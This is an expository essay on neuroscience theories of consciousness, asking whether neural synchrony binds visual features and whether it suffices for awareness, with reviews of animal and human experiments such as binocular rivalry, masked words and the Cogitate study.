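Rodolfo Llinás, a neuroscientist at New York University, puts less emphasis on how far synchrony extends than on which circuits take part in it. The thalamus and the cortex send signals to each other in loops. Specific loops connect the part of the thalamus that handles one sense, such as vision, with the matching area of cortex. Nonspecific loops connect a different part of the thalamus with large regions of the cortex at once. Revonsuo and Newman describe the version of the theory that Llinás and Denis Paré published in 1996, in which both kinds of loop generate 40 Hz oscillations. In this version, the specific loops supply the sensory fragments of an experience, and the nonspecific loops supply a "temporal context" that binds the fragments together.

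Signals from the specific and nonspecific parts of the thalamus reach many of the same cortical columns at different depths, and Llinás proposed that the neurons there respond most strongly when both arrive at once. In his theory, a visual signal that arrives while the nonspecific loop is active becomes part of the current experience. Otherwise, the signal still reaches the cortex but the person does not perceive it. Dreams fit the theory well, since the loops can keep resonating with each other when the senses have little influence on them.

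Llinás found support in the effects of brain damage. Someone who loses a specific part of the thalamus loses the corresponding sense, but damage to the nonspecific part can leave a person unresponsive to anything, even though the specific pathways still work. This unresponsiveness may have another explanation. Singer's 2015 paper discusses deep brain systems whose destruction abolishes all conscious experience, and argues that they only keep the cortex within the narrow range of activity it needs to function. On that view, the nonspecific loops would make experience possible without being part of it.

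Llinás appears to regard resonance between the specific and nonspecific loops as sufficient for experience, at least in a working brain. Synchrony among the specific loops alone would not be enough. A "red" group and a "square" group could fire perfectly in step and still remain fragments, because they would lack the context that the nonspecific loops provide.

Stephen Grossberg, who has developed mathematical models of the brain since the 1960s, uses "resonance" in a different sense. In his adaptive resonance theory, signals from the senses activate a learned category, such as giraffes, which sends back an expectation of a giraffe's features. If the expectation matches the incoming signals well enough, the feature and category levels excite each other, and their activity grows stronger, lasts longer and becomes synchronized. If the match is too poor, the brain resets the category and tries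 another. The main purpose of this process is learning. A brain that changed its memories only during a good match could learn new things without overwriting what it already knew.

Grossberg holds that all conscious states are resonant states, but not that all resonant states are conscious. The hippocampus and the area next to it resonate while an animal learns its way around, and he thinks this resonance, which helps stabilize the animal's memory of places, never becomes conscious. Conscious resonances include neurons that represent sensory or emotional content, such as colours, sounds and feelings. Seeing an object and recognizing it depend on different resonances, so a person can see something without knowing what it is.

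Grossberg's models also include a form of binding that is inherently invisible. One system joins edges into continuous boundaries, even across gaps, and another fills in the surfaces between them with colour and brightness. Grossberg argues that we consciously see only the surfaces. The boundaries determine what shapes we see but have no visible qualities of their own. If he is right, correctly grouping the parts of a contour is not enough to make us consciously see it.

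Grossberg holds that a resonance is conscious if it includes sensory or emotional features. This might seem arbitrary, since these are what people report being conscious of, but he replies that consciousness has a function. Visual processing passes through incomplete and ambiguous stages, and an animal that reached for something based on one of them would often miss. On his account, resonance marks the representation that is complete enough to act on. This explains why a brain would need such a mark, though it is less clear why the mark should be an experience.

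### Resonance as a way of joining experiences

The most ambitious claim for resonance comes from Tam Hunt and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler. Hunt and Schooler (2019), in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, note that resonance occurs in living and non-living things of many kinds, and suggest that a specific combination of gamma, beta and theta synchrony may be a neural correlate of consciousness in mammals. (Beta oscillations are somewhat slower than gamma.)

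Hunt and Schooler's theory starts from panpsychism, which Hunt describes in Nautilus' *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Has an Easy Part We Can Solve* as the view that all matter has some associated mind. On this view, an electron or a single cell would have an extremely simple experience. Hunt and Schooler call this philosophical starting point the hard part of the problem of consciousness. They call the combination problem the easy part, which is explaining how many simple experiences together make up a complex one, such as a person's.

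If matter already has experience, the case for resonance is fairly strong. The parts of the brain then only have to combine, since they are already conscious, and it is reasonable to suppose that they can't do so unless they affect one another quickly and extensively. Hunt and Schooler argue that when parts of the brain share a resonance, the speed and amount of information they exchange rise sharply, and they form a larger conscious whole. The parts that belong to this whole at a given moment determine what its experience is like. According to Closer to Truth's *Hunt and Schooler's General Resonance Theory*, the resonance that matters is mainly that of electromagnetic fields, which the theory identifies with conscious experience itself. Neurons and their signals are necessary for complex consciousness such as ours but not sufficient.

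Hunt and Schooler's theory does make shared resonance sufficient for something conscious, but largely because it assumes that all matter has some experience. If everything has some experience, then synchrony suffices for experience, but so does anything else. The more interesting claim is that shared resonance suffices for a single, combined experience. Someone who rejects panpsychism can accept everything Hunt and Schooler say about the exchange of information and still ask why any of it is conscious.

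Even a panpsychist might want to know why rapidly exchanging information merges two experiences rather than merely connecting them. Two people in conversation exchange information without becoming one person. Hunt and Schooler could reply that conversation is far too slow, and that the parts of a brain affect one another much more directly. That reply makes the difference one of degree, so the theory needs an account of where the threshold lies.

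Feature binding explains object unity, which means that features belong to one perceived object. Their theory instead addresses phenomenal unity, which means that all of a person's experiences at a time belong to one overall experience. In the example with the red square and the green circle, all four groups of neurons oscillate at 40 Hz, but their phases keep the square and the circle apart. The groups might therefore share a resonance that is enough to join experiences but not enough to bind red to square.

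### Awareness before binding

In 1999 the neurobiologists Zeki and Bartels proposed that one brain contains many small consciousnesses, which they call "microconsciousnesses". They hold that each specialized part of the visual system can produce a conscious percept by itself. Activity in the colour system is enough for an experience of colour, and activity in the motion system is enough for an experience of motion. They call binding "postconscious" because it comes later and joins contents that are already conscious, and it need not involve synchrony.

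Their main evidence comes from experiments by Konstantinos Moutoussis and Zeki, in which people watched patterns that kept switching between two colours and between two directions of motion, and judged which colour went with which direction. The viewers made systematic errors, as if they saw a change of colour about 70 to 80 milliseconds before a simultaneous change of direction.

To see how this produces errors, suppose that each colour and each direction lasts 250 milliseconds, and that the viewer sees motion 80 milliseconds later than colour. If a pattern turns red and starts to move upwards at the same instant, the viewer sees red with downward motion for the first 80 milliseconds and red with upward motion for only the remaining 170. For the viewer to see red with upward motion for the full 250 milliseconds, the experimenter would have to turn the pattern red 80 milliseconds after it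 started to move upwards. The viewer would then join a colour and a direction that were not simultaneous on the screen.

Zeki and Bartels infer that the systems for colour and motion are fairly independent and reach awareness at different times. If binding had to finish before the viewer saw anything, we would expect colour and direction to become conscious together, so colour should not seem to come first.

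The inference is not conclusive. The viewers had to compare colour and direction to say which went with which, and a delay in that comparison could produce the same errors even if they first saw both features at the same time. Brain damage gives the theory some further support, since a patient can lose awareness of one kind of visual content and keep the rest. But in a patient who has lost colour vision and still sees motion, most of the brain outside the motion system also still works. Such a case shows that awareness of motion doesn't depend on the colour system, but leaves open whether the motion system could produce an experience by itself.

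Engel and colleagues object to the idea of microconsciousness. They argue that only a person or an animal can be conscious, and that calling a part of the brain conscious treats it as a little person inside the head. They also think that conscious behaviour results from many systems working together, including those for movement, emotion and planning, and that a single visual area could not provide this. They concede, however, that consciousness can be graded and fragmented, and that philosophers may have exaggerated its unity.

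Engel and colleagues reply to the timing experiments that people do eventually join colours and motions correctly, and that something has to explain how. Zeki and Bartels themselves called the binding of microconsciousnesses a "grand problem". Engel and colleagues suggest that synchrony does this binding. This is a fair argument for binding by synchrony, but it doesn't support their claim that awareness requires synchrony. If synchrony joined features that were already conscious, it would come too late to select them for awareness.

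According to Zeki and Bartels's theory, the brain binds a colour to a motion only after both have become conscious. Such binding would count as sufficient for awareness because it never occurs without awareness, even though it would not make anything conscious.

The last column of the table below gives what awareness requires in addition to binding, or in place of it.

| Theory | Is binding necessary for awareness? | Is binding sufficient? | What else does awareness require? |
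|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues | Yes | No | Attention, working memory and structured representation, and perhaps more |
| Newman and Grace | Yes, for the stream of consciousness in working memory | No | A slower gate, controlled from beneath the cortex, that admits bound representations to working memory |
| Prinz | The condition does not mention it | No | Gamma synchrony in intermediate-level representations, which makes them available to working memory |
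| Singer, later view | Yes, on a large scale | Not within one area; across many areas, possibly | Precise and stable synchrony or coherence between distant areas |
| Llinás | Yes | Not within the specific loops alone | Resonance between specific and nonspecific loops |
| Grossberg | Resonance is necessary | No | A resonance that includes sensory or emotional features |
| Hunt and Schooler | Not for simple experience; combined experience needs shared resonance | Shared resonance suffices for combined experience; feature binding is a separate matter | Matter that already has simple experience |
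| Zeki and Bartels | No | Only because it joins features that are already conscious | Activity in a specialized part of the visual system |

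## Does synchrony bind features, and does it track awareness?

Most of the theorists discussed so far assume that synchrony binds features and that some form of it accompanies awareness. Experimenters have tested these assumptions separately. Recordings from monkeys that had to group the parts of an image have mostly counted against binding by synchrony. The link with awareness has better support, but much of the evidence concerns brief synchrony between distant brain areas, which may have little to do with binding an object's color to its shape.

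### Recordings from monkeys that had to group

Recording from an awake animal while it works out which parts of an image belong together is a better test than the 1989 recordings from anaesthetized cats. Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse published such an experiment in 1998, and Shadlen and Movshon thought it was perhaps the most direct test up to that time. Monkeys looked at a field of short lines in which a figure stood out because its lines were oriented differently from those around it. Lamme and Spekreijse recorded from separate sites in the primary visual cortex. Sometimes both sites responded to the same region, figure or background, and sometimes one responded to each, while the lines inside the receptive fields stayed the same. If synchrony marks what belongs together, it should have been stronger when both sites responded to the same region, but they found no difference.

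Shadlen and Movshon had reservations about this result even though it supported their position. The peaks in the correlations were so broad that they might not reflect precisely timed spikes, and Lamme and Spekreijse did not check whether synchrony differed on trials when the monkeys made mistakes. Engel and colleagues object that many of the recorded neurons responded to a wide range of orientations, although only orientation distinguished the figure. They add that synchrony did change when the two orientations were very different, and that other laboratories had found stimulus-dependent synchrony in the same area. They also argue that the result would refute temporal binding only if the primary visual cortex had to solve the binding problem alone. That last argument is reasonable, but it weakens the case for temporal binding too, because the famous cat recordings also came from the primary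 visual cortex.

Shadlen and Movshon proposed a stricter experiment. A monkey would see several overlapping arrows, one of them briefly marked at one end, and would have to look at the other end of that arrow. To do this reliably, it would have to work out which parts belonged to the marked arrow. The experimenters would arrange the arrows so that two recording sites responded either to the same arrow or to different ones.

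In 2004, Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse reported a similar experiment with two curves. The monkeys had to ignore one curve and follow the other, which began where they were looking, and then look at the circle at its far end. Neurons in the primary visual cortex synchronized only weakly, with correlation coefficients of around 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation peaks were about 100 milliseconds wide, as long as four cycles at 40 Hz, and there was no gamma synchrony. On average, synchrony was about as strong between neurons responding to the same curve as between neurons responding to different curves. In one of the three monkeys, the neurons did not synchronize at all. The researchers could also design images in which grouping reduced synchrony.

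These experiments were limited to the primary visual cortex, but *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?* (2005) reports similar results from area MT. Synchrony between spikes depended little on whether the features formed a group. Gamma synchrony between field potentials, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons near an electrode, could be significantly stronger for grouped features. But this difference was small compared with the variation between recording sites, and it shrank when the experimenters covered parts of the stimulus close to the receptive fields. Local differences between the images may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of grouping.

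Other recordings favour temporal binding. Andreas Kreiter and Singer found that neurons in area MT of awake monkeys synchronized more when one bar activated them than when two bars of different orientations did. In cats, neurons in two visual areas synchronized more when they responded to the same surface than to different surfaces. Engel also cites cats with an inward squint and poor vision in the deviating eye. People with this condition often have trouble seeing a detail when other contours are nearby, which might be a failure of binding. In the cats, neurons driven by the weaker eye fired at normal rates but synchronized less. Shadlen and Movshon reply that the study did not properly establish which cats had one weak eye, and that the difference in synchrony was significant in only two of the four cats tested with bars and one of the three tested with gratings.

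Synchrony sometimes varies with the stimulus as the temporal binding hypothesis predicts. However, when monkeys had to group parts of an image to do a task, synchrony did not reliably show which parts they grouped. The second finding is more relevant, because a binding signal should follow the animal's grouping as well as the layout of the image.

### Can the brain use the timing?

A binding signal is useful only if other neurons can detect it. Shadlen and Movshon illustrate the difficulty with a neuron that has ten inputs, each firing at random about 10 times a second. In total, 100 spikes arrive each second, so on average half a spike arrives in any 5-millisecond period. The probability that at least three more spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds of a given spike is

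*P* = 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014.

A neuron that fired only when four spikes arrived this close together would fire by chance about once a second, so real synchrony among its inputs would be easy to notice.

But a neuron in the cortex has thousands of inputs. Shadlen and Movshon estimate that it receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it produces. If it fires 10 times a second and receives 300 spikes for each one, 3,000 arrive every second, or about 15 in every 5 milliseconds. Groups of four would arrive all the time by chance. The neuron might still detect an unusually large burst, but many more than four inputs would have to synchronize.

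Mark Histed and John Maunsell tested in mice whether synchronized spikes have a greater effect than unsynchronized ones. They used light to activate neurons in the primary visual cortex, either with a strong pulse lasting a few milliseconds or with a weaker one lasting 100 milliseconds. As Roelfsema reports, the two kinds of pulse produced about the same number of spikes, and the mice detected them equally well. Pulsing the light at gamma frequencies did not improve detection either. The mice only had to notice that something had happened, so the experiment did not test binding directly. It poses more of a problem for Engel and colleagues' theory, in which synchronized signals reach awareness because they influence other neurons more strongly.

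The best experimental evidence that timing matters comes from an insect study cited by Engel and colleagues. Katrina MacLeod and Gilles Laurent (1996) used drugs to block synchrony without changing average firing rates. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the synchrony themselves. But an animal can tell one stimulus from another without working out which features belong together, and insects have no cortex. The mouse and insect results could both be correct if timing matters in one circuit and not in the other.

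Distance is another problem. Roelfsema says that gamma synchrony falls to zero when neurons are more than a few millimetres apart, but the two ends of a large object can activate neurons centimetres apart in the human primary visual cortex. The 1989 recordings included sites 7 millimetres apart, and Singer's group reported synchrony between the two halves of the brain. However, Roelfsema considers gamma synchrony between areas too weak to bind features.

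Signals also take time to travel. In one recording, spikes in the second visual area came about 3 milliseconds after those in the first, which is 43° of a 40 Hz cycle. After four such steps the delay would be 12 milliseconds, or 173°. Neurons responding to one object would then be almost as far out of phase as the neurons for the red square and the green circle were in the earlier example.

Researchers have also looked for evidence that the brain keeps items apart by encoding them at different phases of an oscillation. When monkeys held two items in memory, information about each peaked at a different phase of the gamma cycle, with the peaks about 5 milliseconds apart. But each item was only about 7 percent easier to read from the neurons at its best phase than at its worst. A red square and a green circle encoded this way would both be present throughout the cycle, each slightly clearer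 at a different phase.

### Binding by firing faster

Roelfsema concludes that the brain uses higher firing rates to mark an object's features as belonging together. When an image appears, neurons first register its features and any familiar combinations. Later, the neurons that respond to an attended object increase their firing in many areas at once.

Suppose a viewer sees a red square beside a green circle and attends to the square. The groups of neurons for "red" and "square" then fire faster than the groups for "green" and "circle". If the colours are swapped, the "green" and "square" groups fire faster. The two scenes therefore produce different patterns of firing rates, even if the neurons don't fire in synchrony.

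In the curve-tracing experiments, neurons responding to the relevant curve fired more than those responding to the other curve. The increase in firing began near the start of the curve and spread along it, and people take longer to trace longer curves. These findings suggest that the increase tracks grouping as it happens, which synchrony did not do.

Roelfsema accepts Singer's point that higher firing rates cannot mark two groups at once, but argues that the brain has this limit too. People who had to trace several curves grouped the parts of only one curve at a time. The brain can still represent familiar combinations of features for several objects at once, because dedicated neurons encode them.

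A bright object also makes neurons fire faster, so a high firing rate could mean either that a feature is bright or that it belongs to the attended object. Roelfsema replies that attention hardly affects the firing of some neurons and strongly affects that of others, so comparing the two kinds can separate the effects of brightness and attention.

He also describes an experiment in which researchers used light to silence the primary visual cortex of mice just after its first response. The mice could still detect a striped patch on a plain grey background but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured background. Separating figure from background therefore required the later activity. But silencing neurons removes both their firing rates and their timing, so this result does not show which of the two is needed.

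The rate account fits the monkey recordings better. If it is right, the brain binds features without using synchrony. No cases in the brain would then support the narrower claim that synchrony suffices for awareness when it binds features. Synchrony might still matter to awareness for some other reason.

### Rivalry in cats with a squint

In 1997, Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues reported an early and influential experiment on synchrony and awareness in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*. They recorded from awake cats that had had a squint since early in life. According to Engel, one of the researchers, mirrors showed each eye a different pattern, and the two patterns drifted in different directions. When the brain cannot merge the two eyes' images, a viewer sees only one at a time, and which one can change although the images stay the same.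 This effect, called binocular rivalry, lets researchers compare responses to the same stimulus when a viewer sees it and when the viewer does not.

Cats can't report what they see, but their eyes follow a drifting pattern. In people, the direction of these eye movements almost perfectly matches the direction of motion they see, so the researchers used the movements to infer which pattern each cat perceived.

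When only one eye saw a pattern, neurons driven by the dominant eye and those driven by the other eye responded equally strongly and synchronized equally well. Under rivalry, neurons responding to the perceived pattern synchronized more and those responding to the suppressed pattern synchronized less, though their firing rates did not differ. In these two early visual areas, synchrony therefore distinguished the perceived pattern from the suppressed one.

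Shadlen and Movshon object that the researchers did not measure the cats' neural activity and perception at the same time. The researchers established which eye dominated in separate sessions, using different stimuli, and assumed that the same eye dominated during the recordings. They probably used separate sessions because the eye movements that revealed the cat's perception would also have moved the pattern across the neurons' receptive fields. Engel says that the researchers tried to minimize these movements while recording.

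Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues avoided this problem by recording from monkeys' neurons while the monkeys reported what they perceived. Firing rates in several visual areas changed with the monkeys' reports. Engel replies that fewer than half the neurons in the early areas changed, and that when their preferred stimulus was suppressed, about as many of these fired more as fired less. Firing rates clearly followed perception only in the inferotemporal cortex, a later area. He suggests that changes in synchrony in the early areas might cause the changes in firing rate there. This is possible, but the cat experiment could not test it because it recorded only from early areas.

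Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Rhythms of Consciousness*, found a related effect in people. During rivalry, switches between percepts were linked in time to bursts of gamma synchrony, which recurred at the slower theta rhythm. People can report a switch themselves, so the researchers did not have to infer it from eye movements. But they recorded from outside the head, which makes it much harder to tell which neurons are synchronized.

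### Seen and unseen words

Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) separated local from long-range synchrony most clearly, in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*. They showed 15 people a word for 33 milliseconds, with a pattern of shapes, called a mask, for 67 milliseconds before and after it. They changed the brightness of the masks so that people could see the word on some trials and not on others. About half a second later a second word appeared, and participants judged whether it matched the first.

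To check that unseen words still had an effect, the experimenters asked 20 other people to sort visible words into natural and man-made things. People sorted a word about 15 milliseconds faster when an unseen word from the same category came first, so the brain had processed the unseen words' meaning.

During the first task, 64 electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, giving 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 pairs. For each pair, Melloni and colleagues calculated a phase-locking value, which is the coherence measure *P* with one arrow for each trial instead of each cycle. A value of 1 means that the phase difference between the two electrodes was the same on every trial.

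| Measure | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (chance is 50%) | 94.5% | 52.2% |
| Strength of local gamma activity, 80–130 ms after the word | Similar | Similar |
| Gamma phase-locking across all pairs, 80–130 ms | Higher | Lower |
| Pairs with significant phase-locking, 40–180 ms | Many, linking the back, upper and front parts of the head | Few |
| Frontal theta activity while remembering the word | Stronger | Weaker |

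The earliest difference Melloni and colleagues detected between seen and unseen words was in phase-locking. It lasted about 100 milliseconds and was statistically significant for only about half that time. Other differences followed, including one in a brain wave that researchers associate with updating working memory.

Scalp recordings can show false synchrony because several electrodes can pick up the same source in the brain. *Distinct MEG correlates of conscious experience, perceptual reversals and stabilization* describes a rivalry study in which a few sources at the back of the brain could explain apparently widespread synchrony. Melloni and colleagues give three reasons to think that a shared source did not produce the synchrony in their experiment. A stronger source should have increased gamma activity, but gamma activity did not differ between seen and unseen words. Phase-locking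 should have been strongest between neighbouring electrodes, but it was more common between distant ones. A shared source should also have produced phase differences of zero, but the measured differences were scattered and did not centre on zero.

The third reason also limits what the result shows about binding. Binding by synchrony needs phase differences close to zero, whereas Melloni and colleagues measured coherence between distant areas. Their result fits Singer's later theory, in which coherence can join the contents of consciousness, but it does not show that the brain bound any features through synchronous firing.

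### Are the percepts conscious, or just bound?

The philosopher Ian Gold raised a more general difficulty about the rivalry experiment. He argued that a conscious percept is always also bound, so the cats' neurons might have synchronized because the perceived pattern was bound rather than because the cats were conscious of it.

Engel and colleagues reply that binding can occur without awareness, as it seems to in some patients with brain damage. They also say that Gold misunderstands their selection theory, which predicts a close relation between binding and awareness. Neither reply removes the confound. Even if binding sometimes occurs without awareness, the cat experiment did not separate the two. The selection theory is one of the explanations that an experiment would have to distinguish.

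To separate binding from awareness, researchers would have to change awareness while keeping binding the same. If synchrony stayed the same too, it would probably be related to binding rather than awareness. If it changed, it would have some connection with awareness beyond binding. The word experiment comes closer to this test than the cat experiment, because the brain apparently recognized the unseen words. But years of reading may have already bound the letters of familiar words together, so the experiment does not show whether the brain bound a new combination of features when the words were unseen.

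Hardcastle compared synchrony with glucose and oxygen, which are only distant causes of awareness. She also suggested that it might merely indicate awareness, as a speedometer indicates a car's speed without moving the car. She argued that the cat experiment did not involve attention, working memory or structured representation, all of which Engel and colleagues consider necessary for awareness. They admit that they did not control attention or memory, but think the experiment did involve structured representation, because a cat has to join local features into one moving pattern to follow it.

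The order of events in the word experiment is slight evidence against synchrony being a mere indicator. Phase-locking changed about 80 milliseconds after the word appeared, before the changes linked to working memory, so those later changes cannot have caused it. Some earlier process could still have caused both the phase-locking and the later changes. Melloni and colleagues say that nobody knows how long-range synchrony would affect later events. They also leave open whether awareness begins with the synchrony or only emerges from the whole series of events after it.

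### When the experience outlasts the synchrony

Antti Revonsuo and his colleagues recorded gamma activity while people viewed random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that look meaningless until the viewer fuses them and sees a shape in depth. Gamma activity increased while people were fusing the patterns. Once they saw the shape, activity was no higher than when they looked at patterns that formed no coherent shape. Revonsuo concluded that synchrony helps to construct a percept but not to maintain it.

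Engel and colleagues suggest several reasons why synchrony might have been missed. The participants probably knew what they would see, so they had little ambiguity to resolve, and they did not have to do anything with the shape. The researchers also measured the strength of gamma activity at individual electrodes, but coherence between electrodes can change while local activity stays the same. The word experiment later showed that this last point is a good one. But with their first point, Engel and colleagues concede much of what Revonsuo claimed, because it implies that a person can go on seeing a shape after the need for synchrony has passed.

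Noreika similarly objects that long-range gamma synchrony is too brief to sustain an experience, and Singer has largely accepted this. Noreika also notes that in the word experiment, when people missed the word, they still saw the flashing masks, yet long-range gamma synchrony did not increase. He takes this as evidence that some visual experiences don't require synchrony. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Melloni and colleagues subtracted the brain's response to the masks alone before comparing the trials, which would have removed most of any synchrony the masks produced.

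The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neutral researchers and supporters of two rival theories, ran a much larger study of experiences that last. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. They all looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

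Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on a network's power to influence itself. Its supporters predicted that early visual areas and areas specialized for faces or objects would stay synchronized in the gamma range for as long as a person saw the image. With the implanted electrodes, the researchers found synchrony only at 2 to 25 Hz, and it lasted less than 0.75 seconds. Most of it could be explained by both areas responding when the image appeared, which makes their signals line up even if the areas do not interact.

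The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, here the probability of the results if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one. For gamma synchrony, these ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 in the implanted electrodes and were all above 3 in the MEG data. A value of 1.15 is almost no evidence either way, and values above 3 are moderate evidence against an effect. A different measure, of whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together, did show gamma-band connections between early visual areas and sites that responded to objects. But those connections were also brief and came from only four patients.

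On a straightforward reading, the results suggest that people can keep seeing a face without sustained gamma synchrony between these areas. This is evidence against integrated information theory's prediction, and against any theory that requires such synchrony throughout an experience. Singer's revised theory, however, requires only brief bursts.

Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledge that noise can easily distort phase estimates from recordings on this scale. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, published in October 2026, argues that the study's more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. Because participants saw every image clearly, the study also cannot show whether the same synchrony would have occurred without awareness.

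### Why a correlation cannot show sufficiency

Synchrony can be strongly correlated with awareness without being sufficient for it. Suppose long-range synchrony occurs on 90 of 100 trials in which people see a word and on 30 of 100 in which they miss it. An experiment would find much more synchrony for seen words on average, but people would have missed the word on 30 of the 120 trials with synchrony. If synchrony were sufficient for awareness, they would have seen the word on all 120.

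These numbers are invented, but the word experiment could not rule out similar ones. A phase-locking value measures how consistent a phase difference is over many trials, so it can't be calculated for a single trial. Melloni and colleagues could therefore show that phase-locking was higher when people saw the words, but not that people saw the word whenever two areas synchronized.

The rivalry experiment has a similar limitation. Synchrony decreased among neurons responding to the suppressed pattern, but this does not show that it disappeared. Anyone who claims that synchrony is sufficient for consciousness has to specify how strong it must be, how far it must extend and how long it must last. Otherwise, they could dismiss any unconscious synchrony as too weak, too local or too short.

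The animals and people in these experiments were also awake, so the results could show at most that synchrony determines which contents a conscious subject experiences. Even if synchrony matched those contents perfectly, the experiments would not show whether the same synchrony would produce any experience under anaesthesia, in deep sleep or during a seizure.

However, a single clear case can refute a claim of sufficiency. The unseen words produced local gamma activity as strong as the seen words did, but participants did little better than chance when judging whether an unseen word matched the next word. If that activity reflects synchrony within small patches of cortex, as Melloni and colleagues assume, then local gamma synchrony is not sufficient for awareness of a word.

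## Can features be bound without awareness?

Gold objected that a conscious percept is also a bound one, so the cats' synchrony in the rivalry experiment could have reflected either binding or consciousness. If the brain sometimes binds features that a person never becomes aware of, binding does not suffice for awareness. Experimenters have found several plausible cases of this, but most involve combinations of features that the visual system may not need synchrony to bind.

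### Hiding a stimulus and detecting a combination

Experimenters hide a stimulus in three main ways. One is masking, which Melloni and colleagues used to hide words. Another is interocular suppression, which relies on binocular rivalry and shows the stimulus to one eye and a stronger image to the other. In the most popular version, continuous flash suppression, the stronger image is a constantly changing, high-contrast pattern. The third, the attentional blink, leaves the stimulus uncovered. People who watch a rapid stream of images for two targets often miss the second if it follows the first by about 300 milliseconds.

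The experimenter then needs a test of awareness and separate evidence that the brain has bound the hidden features. Evidence of binding is hard to get because an unseen red square can affect later behaviour through its colour and its shape even if the brain never joins them. The experimenter therefore has to find an effect that depends on the pairing.

*Binding time* describes the usual behavioural test. When people see something and respond to it, the brain links the features into a temporary record, called an object file or an event file. If the next stimulus repeats one feature but changes another, the old link interferes and people respond more slowly. Psychologists call this delay a partial repetition cost.

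Suppose people respond to two striped patches in a row, and the second patch may repeat the orientation of the first, its location, both or neither. These response times are invented:

| Second patch | Features registered separately | Features bound |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats both | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Repeats orientation only | 530 ms | 545 ms |
| Repeats location only | 520 ms | 535 ms |
| Repeats neither | 550 ms | 550 ms |

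In the middle column, repeating the orientation speeds responses by 20 milliseconds, repeating the location by 30, and repeating both by 50. The two partial repetitions average 525 milliseconds, the same as the other two cases, in which both features repeat or neither does. In the last column, the partial repetitions average 540 milliseconds, 15 milliseconds slower than the other two cases. Separate effects of orientation and location that add up cannot produce this difference.

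Partial repetition costs are an imperfect measure of binding. *What is behind partial repetition costs: Event-files do not fully occupy bound feature codes* notes that it is unclear why the costs occur and that a signalling mechanism may contribute to them alongside binding.

### Masked gratings

The most direct claim of unconscious binding comes from Keizer, Hommel and Lamme (2015), in *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding*. They showed people Gabor patches (small striped patches with blurred edges) and used masks to control whether people were aware of them. They looked for behavioural effects of binding between a patch's orientation and location. The two features appeared to be bound automatically, even when people were unaware of the patch.

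Keizer and colleagues conclude that binding can occur without consciousness, which means binding is not sufficient for consciousness. Their result does not show whether consciousness requires binding.

Orientation and location are an unusual pair, though, because a single neuron in the primary visual cortex can already combine them, for example by responding to vertical stripes in one spot. Suppose such neurons respond more readily for a moment after they have fired. People might then take 520 milliseconds when both features repeat and 550 in the other three cases. Partial repetitions would average 550 milliseconds, and the cases where both or neither feature repeats would average 535. This again gives a partial repetition cost of 15 milliseconds, so the cost alone does not show that the brain has formed a new binding rather than used an existing detector.

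### Illusory shapes

Kanizsa figures require the brain to join parts that are spaced apart. Each figure has discs with a wedge missing, like Pac-Men, placed so that the gaps form the corners of a shape. Viewers see a bright triangle or square with edges that are not on the screen. Turning the discs to face outwards makes the shape disappear, although the parts are much the same.

*Perceptual integration without conscious access* (Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) compared the effects of masking and the attentional blink on these figures. Eleven people looked for two black figures in a stream of red distractors and then reported whether each had contained an illusory surface. The second figure came either 300 milliseconds after the first, within the blink, or at least 600 milliseconds after it. Strong masks followed the second figure on half the trials, and weak, ineffective ones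 followed it on the other half.

Meanwhile, 64 electrodes recorded electrical activity on the scalp (EEG). Fahrenfort and colleagues used recordings from a separate task to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort data, to tell Kanizsa figures from control figures. It was most accurate about 264 milliseconds after a figure appeared. Its accuracy on the different figures also predicted how well people saw the surface in them, accounting for 61 percent of the variation.

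With strong masking, the classifier could no longer detect the illusory surface in the second figure. It could still tell high-contrast figures from low-contrast ones at about 90 milliseconds, so the mask had not erased the stimulus. The attentional blink also made people much worse at reporting the surface, but at 264 milliseconds the classifier detected it about as well as it did without the blink. A signal that varied with people's reports appeared later, at about 406 milliseconds.

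The classifier might have been too crude to detect a moderate loss. Fahrenfort and colleagues tested this on six people, using a mask just strong enough to impair their reports about as much as the blink had. The mask also reduced the classifier's accuracy.

This is good evidence that the blink leaves the joining of the parts mostly intact, but weaker evidence that the joining happened without awareness. The blink lowered accuracy without making the figures invisible, so the average includes trials on which people saw the surface. When the researchers trained a second classifier on responses to the first figure, the blink reduced its accuracy at 264 milliseconds, though less than it reduced the accuracy of people's reports.

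Fahrenfort and colleagues use the words "conscious access" in their title because they connect their result with a debate, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, about whether people experience more than they can access and report. If they do, someone might briefly experience the illusory surface during the attentional blink but fail to register it, which would be binding with awareness but without access. The masked figures fit this view equally well, since in that condition people reported no surface and the classifier found no sign that the parts had been joined.

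Hiding the discs also prevented the illusion in other experiments. Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, asked 17 people which way an illusory triangle pointed when the discs were masked and shown for about 17 milliseconds at a time. As a control, they sometimes showed a real triangle only slightly brighter than the background, and they excluded two more people who could not tell which way it pointed under the same masks. In a second experiment, five trained observers viewed the discs for half a second while flicker too fast to see kept the discs hidden. People who were unaware of the discs did not perceive the illusory contours in either experiment.

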